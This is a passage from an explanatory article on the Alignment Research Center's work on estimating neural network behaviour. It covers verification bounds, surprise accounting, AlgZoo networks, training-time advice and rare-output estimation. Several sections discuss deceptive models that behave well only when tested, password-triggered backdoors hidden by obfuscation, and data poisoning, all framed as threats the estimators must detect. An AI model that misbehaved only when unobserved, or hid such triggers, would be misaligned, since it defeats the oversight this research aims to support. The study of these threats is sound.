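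Training a sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the guaranteed bound on the error in one layer by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the model, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. Their guarantees cover one layer at a time, because current methods cannot track the full set of possible inputs through the whole model.

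### When a bound is worth its price

A guaranteed bound remains true even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The verifier for permutations, for example, takes the explanation as an input, and a false explanation can only weaken its bound. This matters when the explanation comes from someone with a reason to mislead. ARC's estimators accept advice without checking it, so they don't protect against misleading advice.

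But the resulting bound is loose. The cubic proof shows that the networks which find the largest of four numbers are wrong at most 4.7 per cent of the time on average, but their true error rate is about 0.08 per cent, nearly sixty times lower. An engineer who used the bound to choose between two such networks might pick the worse one because it was easier to analyse. A bound this loose on the chance of a catastrophe would be useless unless the bound itself was tiny.

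ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, and proving that no pattern exists is generally very hard. A heuristic explanation doesn't have to rule out these interactions, because it presumes independence by default. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the same networks that find the largest number. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

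A best guess is more useful for comparing networks, guiding training or estimating a small probability, where a loose bound gives almost no information. A regulator deciding whether to license a system might still want a guarantee, because a best guess can be badly wrong without warning if the search for patterns missed an important one. For now, this choice exists only for very small networks, because nobody can produce a useful bound on a large network's overall accuracy.

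### Surprise accounting

Proof length and tightness are measured in different units, so it is hard to say whether a short proof with a loose bound shows more understanding than a long one with a tight bound. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which gives an explanation a single score in bits, where lower is better. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. The score is the surprise in the facts that the explanation had to point out, plus the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once we know them.

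ARC's example is a circuit with two halves built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Both halves take the same eight bits as input, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

| Facts in the explanation | Bits for the facts | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
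| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 256 ones carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs 1 for three-quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching positions in the circuit's two halves, which makes the halves tend to give opposite outputs and raises the chance of a 1 from 75 to about 78 per cent. Finally, each of the seven AND or OR gates in one half has the opposite gate in the other, so the halves always give opposite outputs. Since one half always outputs 1, the circuit does too.

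Only the last explanation is a proof, but the score also measures the progress made by the others. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and removes just over 15, so it hardly improves the score until someone finds the final pattern. An automatic search that kept only facts with a large immediate benefit could miss the NOT-gate pattern.

The score can also help show when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing one half at random and building the other half as its exact opposite, so there should be no further pattern unless one arose by accident. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the weights. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this a full understanding. By the same rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorized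 facts if no other explanation scores lower.

Applying the score to a real network takes judgement, because someone has to decide which facts count as surprising, and usually nobody knows exactly how much optimization went into the weights. The size of the weights in bits gives an upper limit, but it can be far too high. ARC now concentrates on matching sampling, partly because mean squared error is easier to work with. It also expects matching sampling to be easier than reaching a full understanding.

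### AlgZoo

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. They are transformers and recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons at each step. Researchers trained them on four families of simple tasks. ARC has spent by far the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and has published analyses of three of them:

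| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Nearly exact, with far less compute than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led to a handmade version that is always right. If the inputs are 3 and 5, its two hidden neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step, then ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 after the second. The first position's score is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is 2. The second position's score is the negative of that, −2. The first position has the higher score, so the network correctly picks 3 as the smaller number. For any inputs x₀ and x₁, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

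The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its output is linear within each of several wedges of the input plane. In most wedges, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In two wedges, the network compares multiples of x₀ and x₁ whose coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only in a thin sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

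This estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar accuracy. In surprise accounting, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that training needed to make those coefficients agree, and considers the network fully understood.

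The number of pieces to check by brute force grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its two estimates, which used different amounts of compute, roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC tested the method by adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version of the network that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

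The 432-parameter network has too many pieces for either approach, so ARC looked for hidden neurons with a recognizable purpose. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if none was positive. Another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. After the sequence 1, 4, 2, 6, the first neuron holds 4 and the second holds 2. Three more neurons build on these values. One measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum so far, and the other two do the same but each leaves one particular earlier number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

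ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has 16 and must do at least part of the task differently. Five of those 16 have an approximate description. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade design. ARC also could not account for the errors in the five descriptions, which matter more as the neurons get more complicated. The analysis explains a good deal about the network but does not provide enough information to calculate its accuracy.

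ARC has set an open challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. It says success would be a major breakthrough, as it would be for most of the larger networks in the collection. Any language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so ARC thinks that fully understanding language models practically requires fully understanding these networks first. The story-writing model from the crosscoder study is tiny by current standards, but it is about 76,000 times larger than the 432-parameter network.

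ARC treats these analyses as a warm-up for algorithms that would find and use a network's structure automatically, and doesn't plan to close that gap by hand. Such an algorithm might be able to use structure that people can't follow, so the failure at 432 parameters doesn't show that mechanistic estimation is impossible for trained networks. But when ARC published the collection, it had no algorithm that could succeed there either.

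## Trained networks and the advice an estimator needs

Cumulant propagation relies on the assumption that no single relation between a few neurons matters much, but gradient descent strengthens whichever relations lower the loss. To do well on a trained network, an estimator needs advice that identifies those relations. Nobody yet has a general way to write or find such advice.

### Relations that truncation discards

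Let a and b be the activations of two neurons, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of each other. A third neuron's activation, c, is also +1 or −1. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its average depends on how c is related to a and b:

| Relation | Covariances | Third-order cumulant κ(a, b, c) | Average output |
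|---|---|---|---|
| c is an independent coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| c = ab | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| c = −ab | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The means and covariances are the same in every row, so an estimator that tracks only those gives about 0.11 for all three networks. In a random network of width 256, a third-order cumulant is typically about 0.004, and dropping it adds little error.

Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example, but the same problem can occur with more neurons. If one neuron's activation is the product of seven others, any seven of the eight are independent, and the relation appears only in the eighth-order cumulant. A layer of 256 neurons has about 400 trillion groups of eight, which is far too many to track, but a single line of advice naming the right group would be enough.

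The Alignment Research Center suspects that advice about which higher-order relations to track could adapt its algorithm to trained networks. The unmodified algorithm may work less well even early in training. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network on their own estimates of its loss, it learned slightly less efficiently than it did with estimates from ordinary sampling. They suggest this may be because their estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

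### An induction over training steps

ARC hopes to build up the advice during training, as in a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. It still lacks an algorithm that takes good advice for the current weights and corrects it after one gradient step. Repeating this correction until training ends would give good advice for the finished network.

Under the "train and explain" statement, updating the advice can take only about as much compute as training. The advice also has to stay about as long as the weights, so it cannot be a log of everything that happened during training. Over 100,000 steps, a log with one number per weight per step would be about 100,000 times too long.

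Errors could also build up, because an approximate induction, unlike a mathematical one, can lose accuracy at each step. If every update made the estimator's error 0.01 per cent larger, the error after 100,000 steps would be about 22,000 times its original size. The updates therefore have to correct earlier errors as well as record new structure. ARC's work on a network with one trained layer addressed this problem but solved only part of it.

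### Splitting the weights into structure and noise

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. They take the idea from Terence Tao, who has written about a similar split in number theory.

For example, let a layer's weight matrix be R + 10uvᵀ, where R is a random 256 × 256 matrix whose entries have a typical size of 0.09, and u and v are vectors of length 1 with entries of ±1/16. Each entry of the structured part 10uvᵀ is only ±0.04, so no individual weight looks unusual. But for Gaussian inputs x, the structured part gives the layer's output a variance of 100 in the direction u, compared with about 2 from the random part. An estimator given u and v as advice can treat v·x as a separate variable and apply the method for random networks to the rest. This advice consists of about 500 numbers,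 far fewer than the 65,536 in the matrix.

In this case, a standard matrix decomposition would find u and v, because the random part stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2.8. Structure that involves several layers and their activation functions, like the product of seven neurons, may not show up in any single matrix. The remaining weights may also depend on the structured part, since training adjusted both together. Wu and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

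### Weights that look typical

More generally, the advice could describe a new distribution of weights, chosen so that the network's actual weights look like a random draw from it. Suppose a network has a million weights of one bit each, and 900,000 of them are 1s. That is 800 standard deviations above the expected number if the weights came from fair coin flips, but exactly the expected number if each weight had a 90 per cent chance of being 1.

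Such a description also compresses the weights, because a standard code based on the 90 per cent figure can store them in about 469,000 bits. The description would also turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, the kind ARC has had some success with. But an estimator that works for most draws from a distribution can still fail on a few, and the actual weights might be among those few if training selected them for a property that the description leaves out.

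The Alignment Research Center doubts that this idea works quite as stated, and its counterexample uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network applies such a function to its own weights θ to produce a string h, then uses h to process its input. Someone could try random settings of θ until h began with twenty zeros, which would take about a million tries. The chosen θ would look random, and finding another like it would take about a million more tries. Yet the zeros in h could completely change what the network does. Useful advice would have to describe h, which is only an intermediate result, so compressing the weights is not enough in general.

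### Short descriptions that take too long to use

In the theory of compression, the exact measure of a string's structure is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself.

Any unusual property of a network's weights lowers their Kolmogorov complexity. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the weights has some simple property, we can identify a setting by its position in a list of all the settings that have it, which saves about 100 bits. But nobody could write out that list, so an estimator can't use the shorter description.

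Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives a more practical example, AlphaZero, a neural network that learned to play board games without a training set. A random seed and a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm determine all of its weights. To use this description directly, an estimator would have to repeat the whole training run, which would only produce the weights it already had.

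Winer suggests that the advice might therefore be a series of programs, starting with the shortest and slowest, each longer and faster than the one before. He would measure their structure by sophistication, which leaves out random detail. Roughly, the sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For the million one-bit weights, a very short program can describe the set of all strings with 900,000 ones. The other 469,000 or so bits only pick out one member of that set, so they don't count toward the string's sophistication.

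No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication exactly. Versions that allow only programs that finish within a fixed time limit are computable and closer to what an estimator needs. Winer admits these ideas are half-baked, and he does not say how an estimator would turn such a series of programs into a number.

### Programs that hide their structure

Someone might also hide a network's structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be rewritten so that its code is unreadable but its outputs stay the same. Formally, if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody with a feasible amount of computing time can tell which of the two a rewritten program came from.

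Suppose a program behaves well unless its input contains a secret 128-bit password. If the code were suitably obfuscated, an inspector who had only the finished code could not find the password or tell whether there was one. A neural network is also a program, so its weights could hide a trigger in the same way. In the worst case, no efficient analysis of finished weights can find all the structure in them.

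The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore proposes to monitor training and record structure as it enters the weights. Every fact the network learned would also go into the advice. For example, a network might learn that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. Even if no human knew this, the advice would include it, so the estimator could take the damage into account. ARC believes that such monitoring is necessary for estimates to stay accurate when a model has been trained to mislead.

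Watching training solves the simplest version of the problem. If a developer trains a readable network and then obfuscates it, the training record contains the readable version, and advice about that version still predicts the outputs. Watching training helps less if no readable version existed, for instance because the training program was obfuscated. This case doesn't technically refute ARC's conjecture, which allows a different explaining algorithm for each training algorithm. The explaining algorithm can therefore have the secret behind the obfuscation built in, although someone would have to know that secret to write the algorithm.

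Ordinary gradient descent is not obfuscated, and there is no obvious reason for it to produce obfuscated weights. But a full record of training shows only how far each weight moved at each step. An algorithm still has to work out what structure those movements created, and ARC has no algorithm that does. Access to training only removes one argument that this is impossible.

There is also a practical difficulty. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes a scenario in which ARC finishes its method and takes it to an AI company that is still building on a base model from 2024. Nobody would have recorded that model's structure as it formed. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

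### Inputs without a formula

Even a complete explanation of a network would not be enough to calculate its average output on real inputs, because that average also depends on how often each input occurs. Nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot, and no analysis of the model's weights can show how often they ask for homework help or relationship advice.

Winer proposes learning the input distribution from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. He thinks this is consistent with ARC's ban on sampling the model, because training may have optimized the model to fool its testers, while nobody has optimized the world to fool them. He notes one exception, data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data.

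His simplest example has inputs from a one-dimensional Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Given T sample inputs, we could run the model f on each of them and average the outputs. Or we could use the samples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate the average of f over the resulting Gaussian. Both methods have a mean squared error proportional to 1/T, but the second usually has a smaller constant. With a variance of 1 and a true mean of 0, the errors for large T are:

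| Model f(x) | Averaging the outputs | Estimating the mean first |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.34/T | 0.25/T |
| 1 if x is above 3, otherwise 0 | 0.00135/T | 0.00002/T |

The second method needs about a quarter fewer samples for ReLU, and nearly 70 times fewer for the rare event.

This advantage depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has heavier tails, the chance of exceeding 3 is about 0.7 per cent. Averaging the outputs converges to the correct value, but the second method converges to 0.13 per cent. The error from a wrong assumption is worst for rare events, where the method's expected advantage is also greatest.

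For realistic data, Winer suggests richer families of distributions, such as Gaussian noise passed through a generative model with unknown parameters. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* pointed out that the generative model is then another trained network that needs an explanation. Fischer and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits are a small precedent, since they started from measured statistics of real images. But Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real inputs, and his expectation that mechanistic methods can often beat sampling on them is untested for large networks.

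### Which facts need an explanation

Matolcsi worried most about what he calls empirical regularities, facts that a network has picked up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, and nothing inside the network explains it further. ARC's method has to accept such facts as given. But it can't accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, because a deceptive model may also behave well whenever anyone tests it. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts the method should accept.

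He also worried about how a search for explanations would divide its limited compute. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that is rewarded for connecting facts might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety.

One commenter replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. It memorizes some facts and finds general rules for others without anyone specifying which, so a search for explanations might copy its approach. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent only has to find whatever improves the network's predictions, while a search for explanations would have to find deception reliably, even when the deception made no difference to performance.

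ARC had already acknowledged in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that there is no simple intuitive reason to expect the search for explanations to be tractable, and had called the search the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. The goal was also unclear to some of ARC's staff. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that when outsiders asked him what it meant for an argument to explain a behaviour, he could not answer.

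Matolcsi also doubts that every mathematical truth has a simple explanation. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. According to Matolcsi, mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He put the chance of ARC's full plan succeeding at about zero.

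In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, posted a detailed reply. When Matolcsi was there, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, as regularities that needed no explanation. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept without explanation only facts about an unknown input distribution. For example, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning.

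The reply also gives a different answer to the problem of limited compute. ARC now wants a single explanation, about as long as the weights, of all the structure the network has learned. The explanation would leave out unimportant details that have no structure, and the estimator would work these out as its computing budget grew. Nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours to explain.

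ARC must still choose which facts to learn from the data. It would look for the simplest facts that are enough to predict the training loss and certain intermediate quantities. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC expects a preference for simplicity to rule it out. That expectation is plausible, but it depends on how the method measures simplicity, and ARC has not yet tested it. The reply concedes that the new plan is more ambitious than the old one. The new plan is also easier to prove wrong, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling the unexplained part a regularity.

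### Results on trained networks

Winer's 2026 overview warned that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case. Later that year, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". He presumably meant with general methods, since ARC had already analysed the smallest AlgZoo networks by hand.

A commenter in the same discussion claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights. The evidence is a summary that the commenter had a language model write. It gives both the calculated and the sampled accuracy as 0.953019, with a difference of exactly zero. An independent calculation would be unlikely to match a sampled figure that closely, because estimating accuracy to six decimal places takes tens of billions of samples. We would expect an exact match if the tool had broken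 down the results of the same samples, which would not be a mechanistic estimate. The code is private, so nobody else can check whether it did.

Outside ARC, Kuang and Lin's *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) tested related methods on trained Bayesian networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. It took several methods that propagate means and variances and compared their results with predictions averaged over many samples. The paper's own method, which calculates the effect of each activation function on a Gaussian exactly, came closest to these averages. Gaussian approximations can therefore be useful in some trained networks. But the randomness in this test came from the weights, and it did not establish whether the formulas were more accurate than sampling for the same compute.

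The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also suggested estimating the average output of random, untrained recurrent networks as an intermediate problem. These networks apply the same weights at every step, so complicated structure can arise by chance much more easily than in a random MLP. An estimator would have to find that structure without any advice. ARC expects this to be much harder than the MLP problem, and thinks a solution might be major progress towards an estimator that works for every architecture.

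## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

One reason ARC wants estimates for trained networks is to measure behaviour too rare to appear in testing. Low probability estimation means estimating the chance that a model's output has some property when a feasible number of samples would probably never show it. The estimator takes a model M, an input distribution and a test C that returns 1 or 0, and estimates the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from that distribution. The catastrophe detector from the first section is one possible C.

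Rare outputs matter when a model runs very often. A system that answers a billion requests a day will give a one-in-a-billion answer about once a day. They also matter when the inputs change after testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives as its hardest case a deceptive model that looks for signs that it is being tested and misbehaves only in real use. A tester could define an input distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe over that distribution. The tester would have to define "catastrophe" so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident.

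### Scoring very small estimates

Mean squared error is a poor score for this task. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, guessing zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ is far more informative, but its squared error is 81 times larger. In a test with many events, the most probable ones also dominate the total. An error of 10 per cent on a probability of 10⁻⁵ adds a million times more to the total than guessing zero for the 10⁻⁹ event.

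Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, and lower is better:

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 94 |
| Zero | infinite |

The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so the best strategy is to report your expected value of p. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the best report is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Squared error on the logarithms also depends only on the ratio between the estimate and p, but the best report under it would be 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower.

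Many methods return exactly zero for some events, which would make their loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, where b turns a zero into a small positive number. For each method and input distribution, they chose the a, b and c that minimized the loss, scoring each event with values fitted to the other events. But this fit uses the true probabilities of other rare events, which nobody would have in practice.

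### The test on small language models

This was ARC's first experimental paper. It used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web pages and Python code. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so all the randomness came from the input.

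The experiments used eight hand-designed input distributions, each producing sequences of 21 to 34 tokens. One imitated hexadecimal strings, and others used words from English or Spanish text, or tokens from Python code. Another began with "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In every distribution, the tokens were independent of one another, so the English samples were common words in random order.

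For each model and distribution, the task was to estimate how often the model would output each of up to 256 target tokens. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running the model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion). Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ model runs (about 65,000) per token, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only at the end, to avoid tuning the methods to the test.

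### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

One family of methods is importance sampling, the reweighting technique from the section on the matching sampling principle. Suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular positions both contain the word "red", and each independently contains it one time in a thousand. The true probability is one in a million. If we put "red" in each position half the time, a quarter of the inputs will produce the target. We weight each of these inputs by how likely it was under the original distribution relative to the new one, which is (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The average is then 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and a few dozen runs are enough for a rough estimate.

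The difficulty is finding a good new distribution. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It makes the tokens with higher estimates more likely, draws new inputs, and repeats. The method treats every position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match.

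The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target's logit is high. It proposes changes using a procedure adapted from an algorithm for finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other family, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to its activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. The simplest version measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit and fits a Gaussian to that gap. The estimate is the probability, under the Gaussian, that the gap is zero or less.

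Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n inputs and records the last activations for each, a list of 512 numbers that one final matrix turns into logits. It transforms these lists so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then splits each list into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along a single direction chosen for the target, and b is everything else. Under the presumption of independence, QLD treats a and b as independent, so it can combine the a from any input with the b from any input, which gives n² combinations. The estimate is the fraction of combinations for which the final matrix would give the target the highest logit.

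For example, suppose a and b are single numbers, the model outputs the target when a + b is at least 5, and three runs give the pairs (a, b) = (0, 2), (1, 0) and (3, 0). None of these pairs adds up to 5, but the a from the last run and the b from the first do, so one of the nine combinations succeeds and the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the values of a lets the program count the successes without checking every combination.

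The gain depends on how evenly the two parts affect the output. Wu and Hilton calculate that, for Gaussian a and b that matter equally, QLD needs about 1/√p runs to detect an event of probability p, or 10,000 runs when p is 10⁻⁸. That rises to about 28,000 if b has twice the weight of a, and to 10⁸, the same as plain sampling, if only a matters. Wu and Hilton therefore chose the direction of the smallest rescaled activation that would produce the target.

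### Importance sampling came first

These are the average losses over the eight input distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

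The last row stands in for plain sampling, because almost all of plain sampling's estimates would be zero and the fit would turn them into one constant. On average, both kinds of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than plain sampling. Even the best result on the four-layer model, 1.48, is the score a method would get if its estimates were always 11 times too high.

The ranking of the methods varied between distributions. On Spanish text, QLD beat both kinds of importance sampling for the one-layer model. The random walk did better than the other importance sampling method on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. ARC notes that more advanced sampling methods already existed and might have done even better, but its researchers did not try them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

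QLD can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one. The table does not show this practical advantage.

### Estimates without an example

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and it returns zero if it finds none. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled string of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of any given hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Extrapolation can in principle work in such cases because it doesn't need to find an input that produces the rare output. It could also lead to new ways of training a model to avoid rare outputs.

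QLD is only partly mechanistic, and Wu's 2025 thesis calls activation extrapolation a hybrid of deductive estimation and sampling. The deductive part uses the final matrix and presumes independence. The earlier layers affect the estimate only through the sampled activations. If a secret password switched on a mechanism in those layers and no sampled input contained the password, the fitted distribution would not reflect that mechanism.

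The independence assumption is also wrong for these models. Rescaling removes correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its loss fell at first but levelled off above that of importance sampling. More samples should have removed the error from an uneven split between a and b, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

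### How the choice of score changes the ranking

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without fitting the estimates to the true probabilities. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

They replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with a family of scores that stay finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the basic form is the integral

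∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q.

With ε = 0, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss when α is 2 and half the squared error when α is 0. A small positive ε keeps the score finite when q is zero. When α is about 1.5, an estimate ten times too high scores about the same as one ten times too low, and a larger α makes underestimates count for more. A further weighting keeps the more probable events from dominating the average.

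Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event is about as likely as 30 coin flips all landing heads. The method starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model. It discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back past the cutoff. It repeats these steps until the remaining activations produce the target, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the probability.

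With the roughly symmetric score, the new method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks might prefer this bias, but someone who has to investigate every alarm would not. The results also suggest that the fit may have helped importance sampling in the original ranking by replacing its estimates of zero.

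The new method is no more mechanistic than QLD. It fits its distribution to sampled activations and approximates the 512 rescaled coordinates as independent. Both methods can count activations that no actual text would produce.

The "true" probabilities are also noisy. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu found this noise small compared with the methods' errors, but it makes scores on the rarest tokens less reliable.

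### A threshold on random networks

In 2026 Wu and colleagues tested a fully mechanistic method on rare events, using MLPs of width 256 with random weights. The networks had four hidden layers. The last used a threshold instead of ReLU, so each neuron in it output 1 if its pre-activation was above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of such a neuron is the probability that its pre-activation is above 3. They estimated this probability with the factorized version of cumulant propagation, tracking cumulants up to the third order.

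Cumulant propagation took about as much compute as N = 5,695 forward passes. At probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about one in 570,000, its relative error was under 30 per cent, while plain sampling did worse than guessing zero. Sampling would have needed about six million runs to match that accuracy. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about one in 57 million. Beyond that, no method was clearly better than guessing zero.

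Two of the baselines combined sampling with extrapolation. One estimated each neuron's mean and variance from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail, much like the Gaussian fit to the logit gap in the language model test. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples. For probabilities below 1/N, the second did better than the first, and cumulant propagation did better than both. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead of from samples gave about the same accuracy as the first baseline, so most of the first baseline's error came from the Gaussian assumption.

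A simple calculation shows why the third cumulant matters so much in the tail. Suppose a pre-activation has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, and the threshold is 4. A Gaussian would cross it with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The Hermite expansion adds a correction of

0.1 × (4² − 1) × φ(4)/6 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵,

where φ(4) is the height of the standard bell curve at 4. This small amount of skew doubles the estimate. If the third cumulant were −0.1, the estimate would be slightly negative, which is impossible for a probability. At a threshold of 6, the correction is more than three times the Gaussian value, so the terms left out of the series probably matter too. Cumulant propagation can therefore be expected to fail for sufficiently rare events.

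### Comparing the two tests

| | Language models | Random MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained | Random |
| Inputs | Independent tokens | Gaussian noise |
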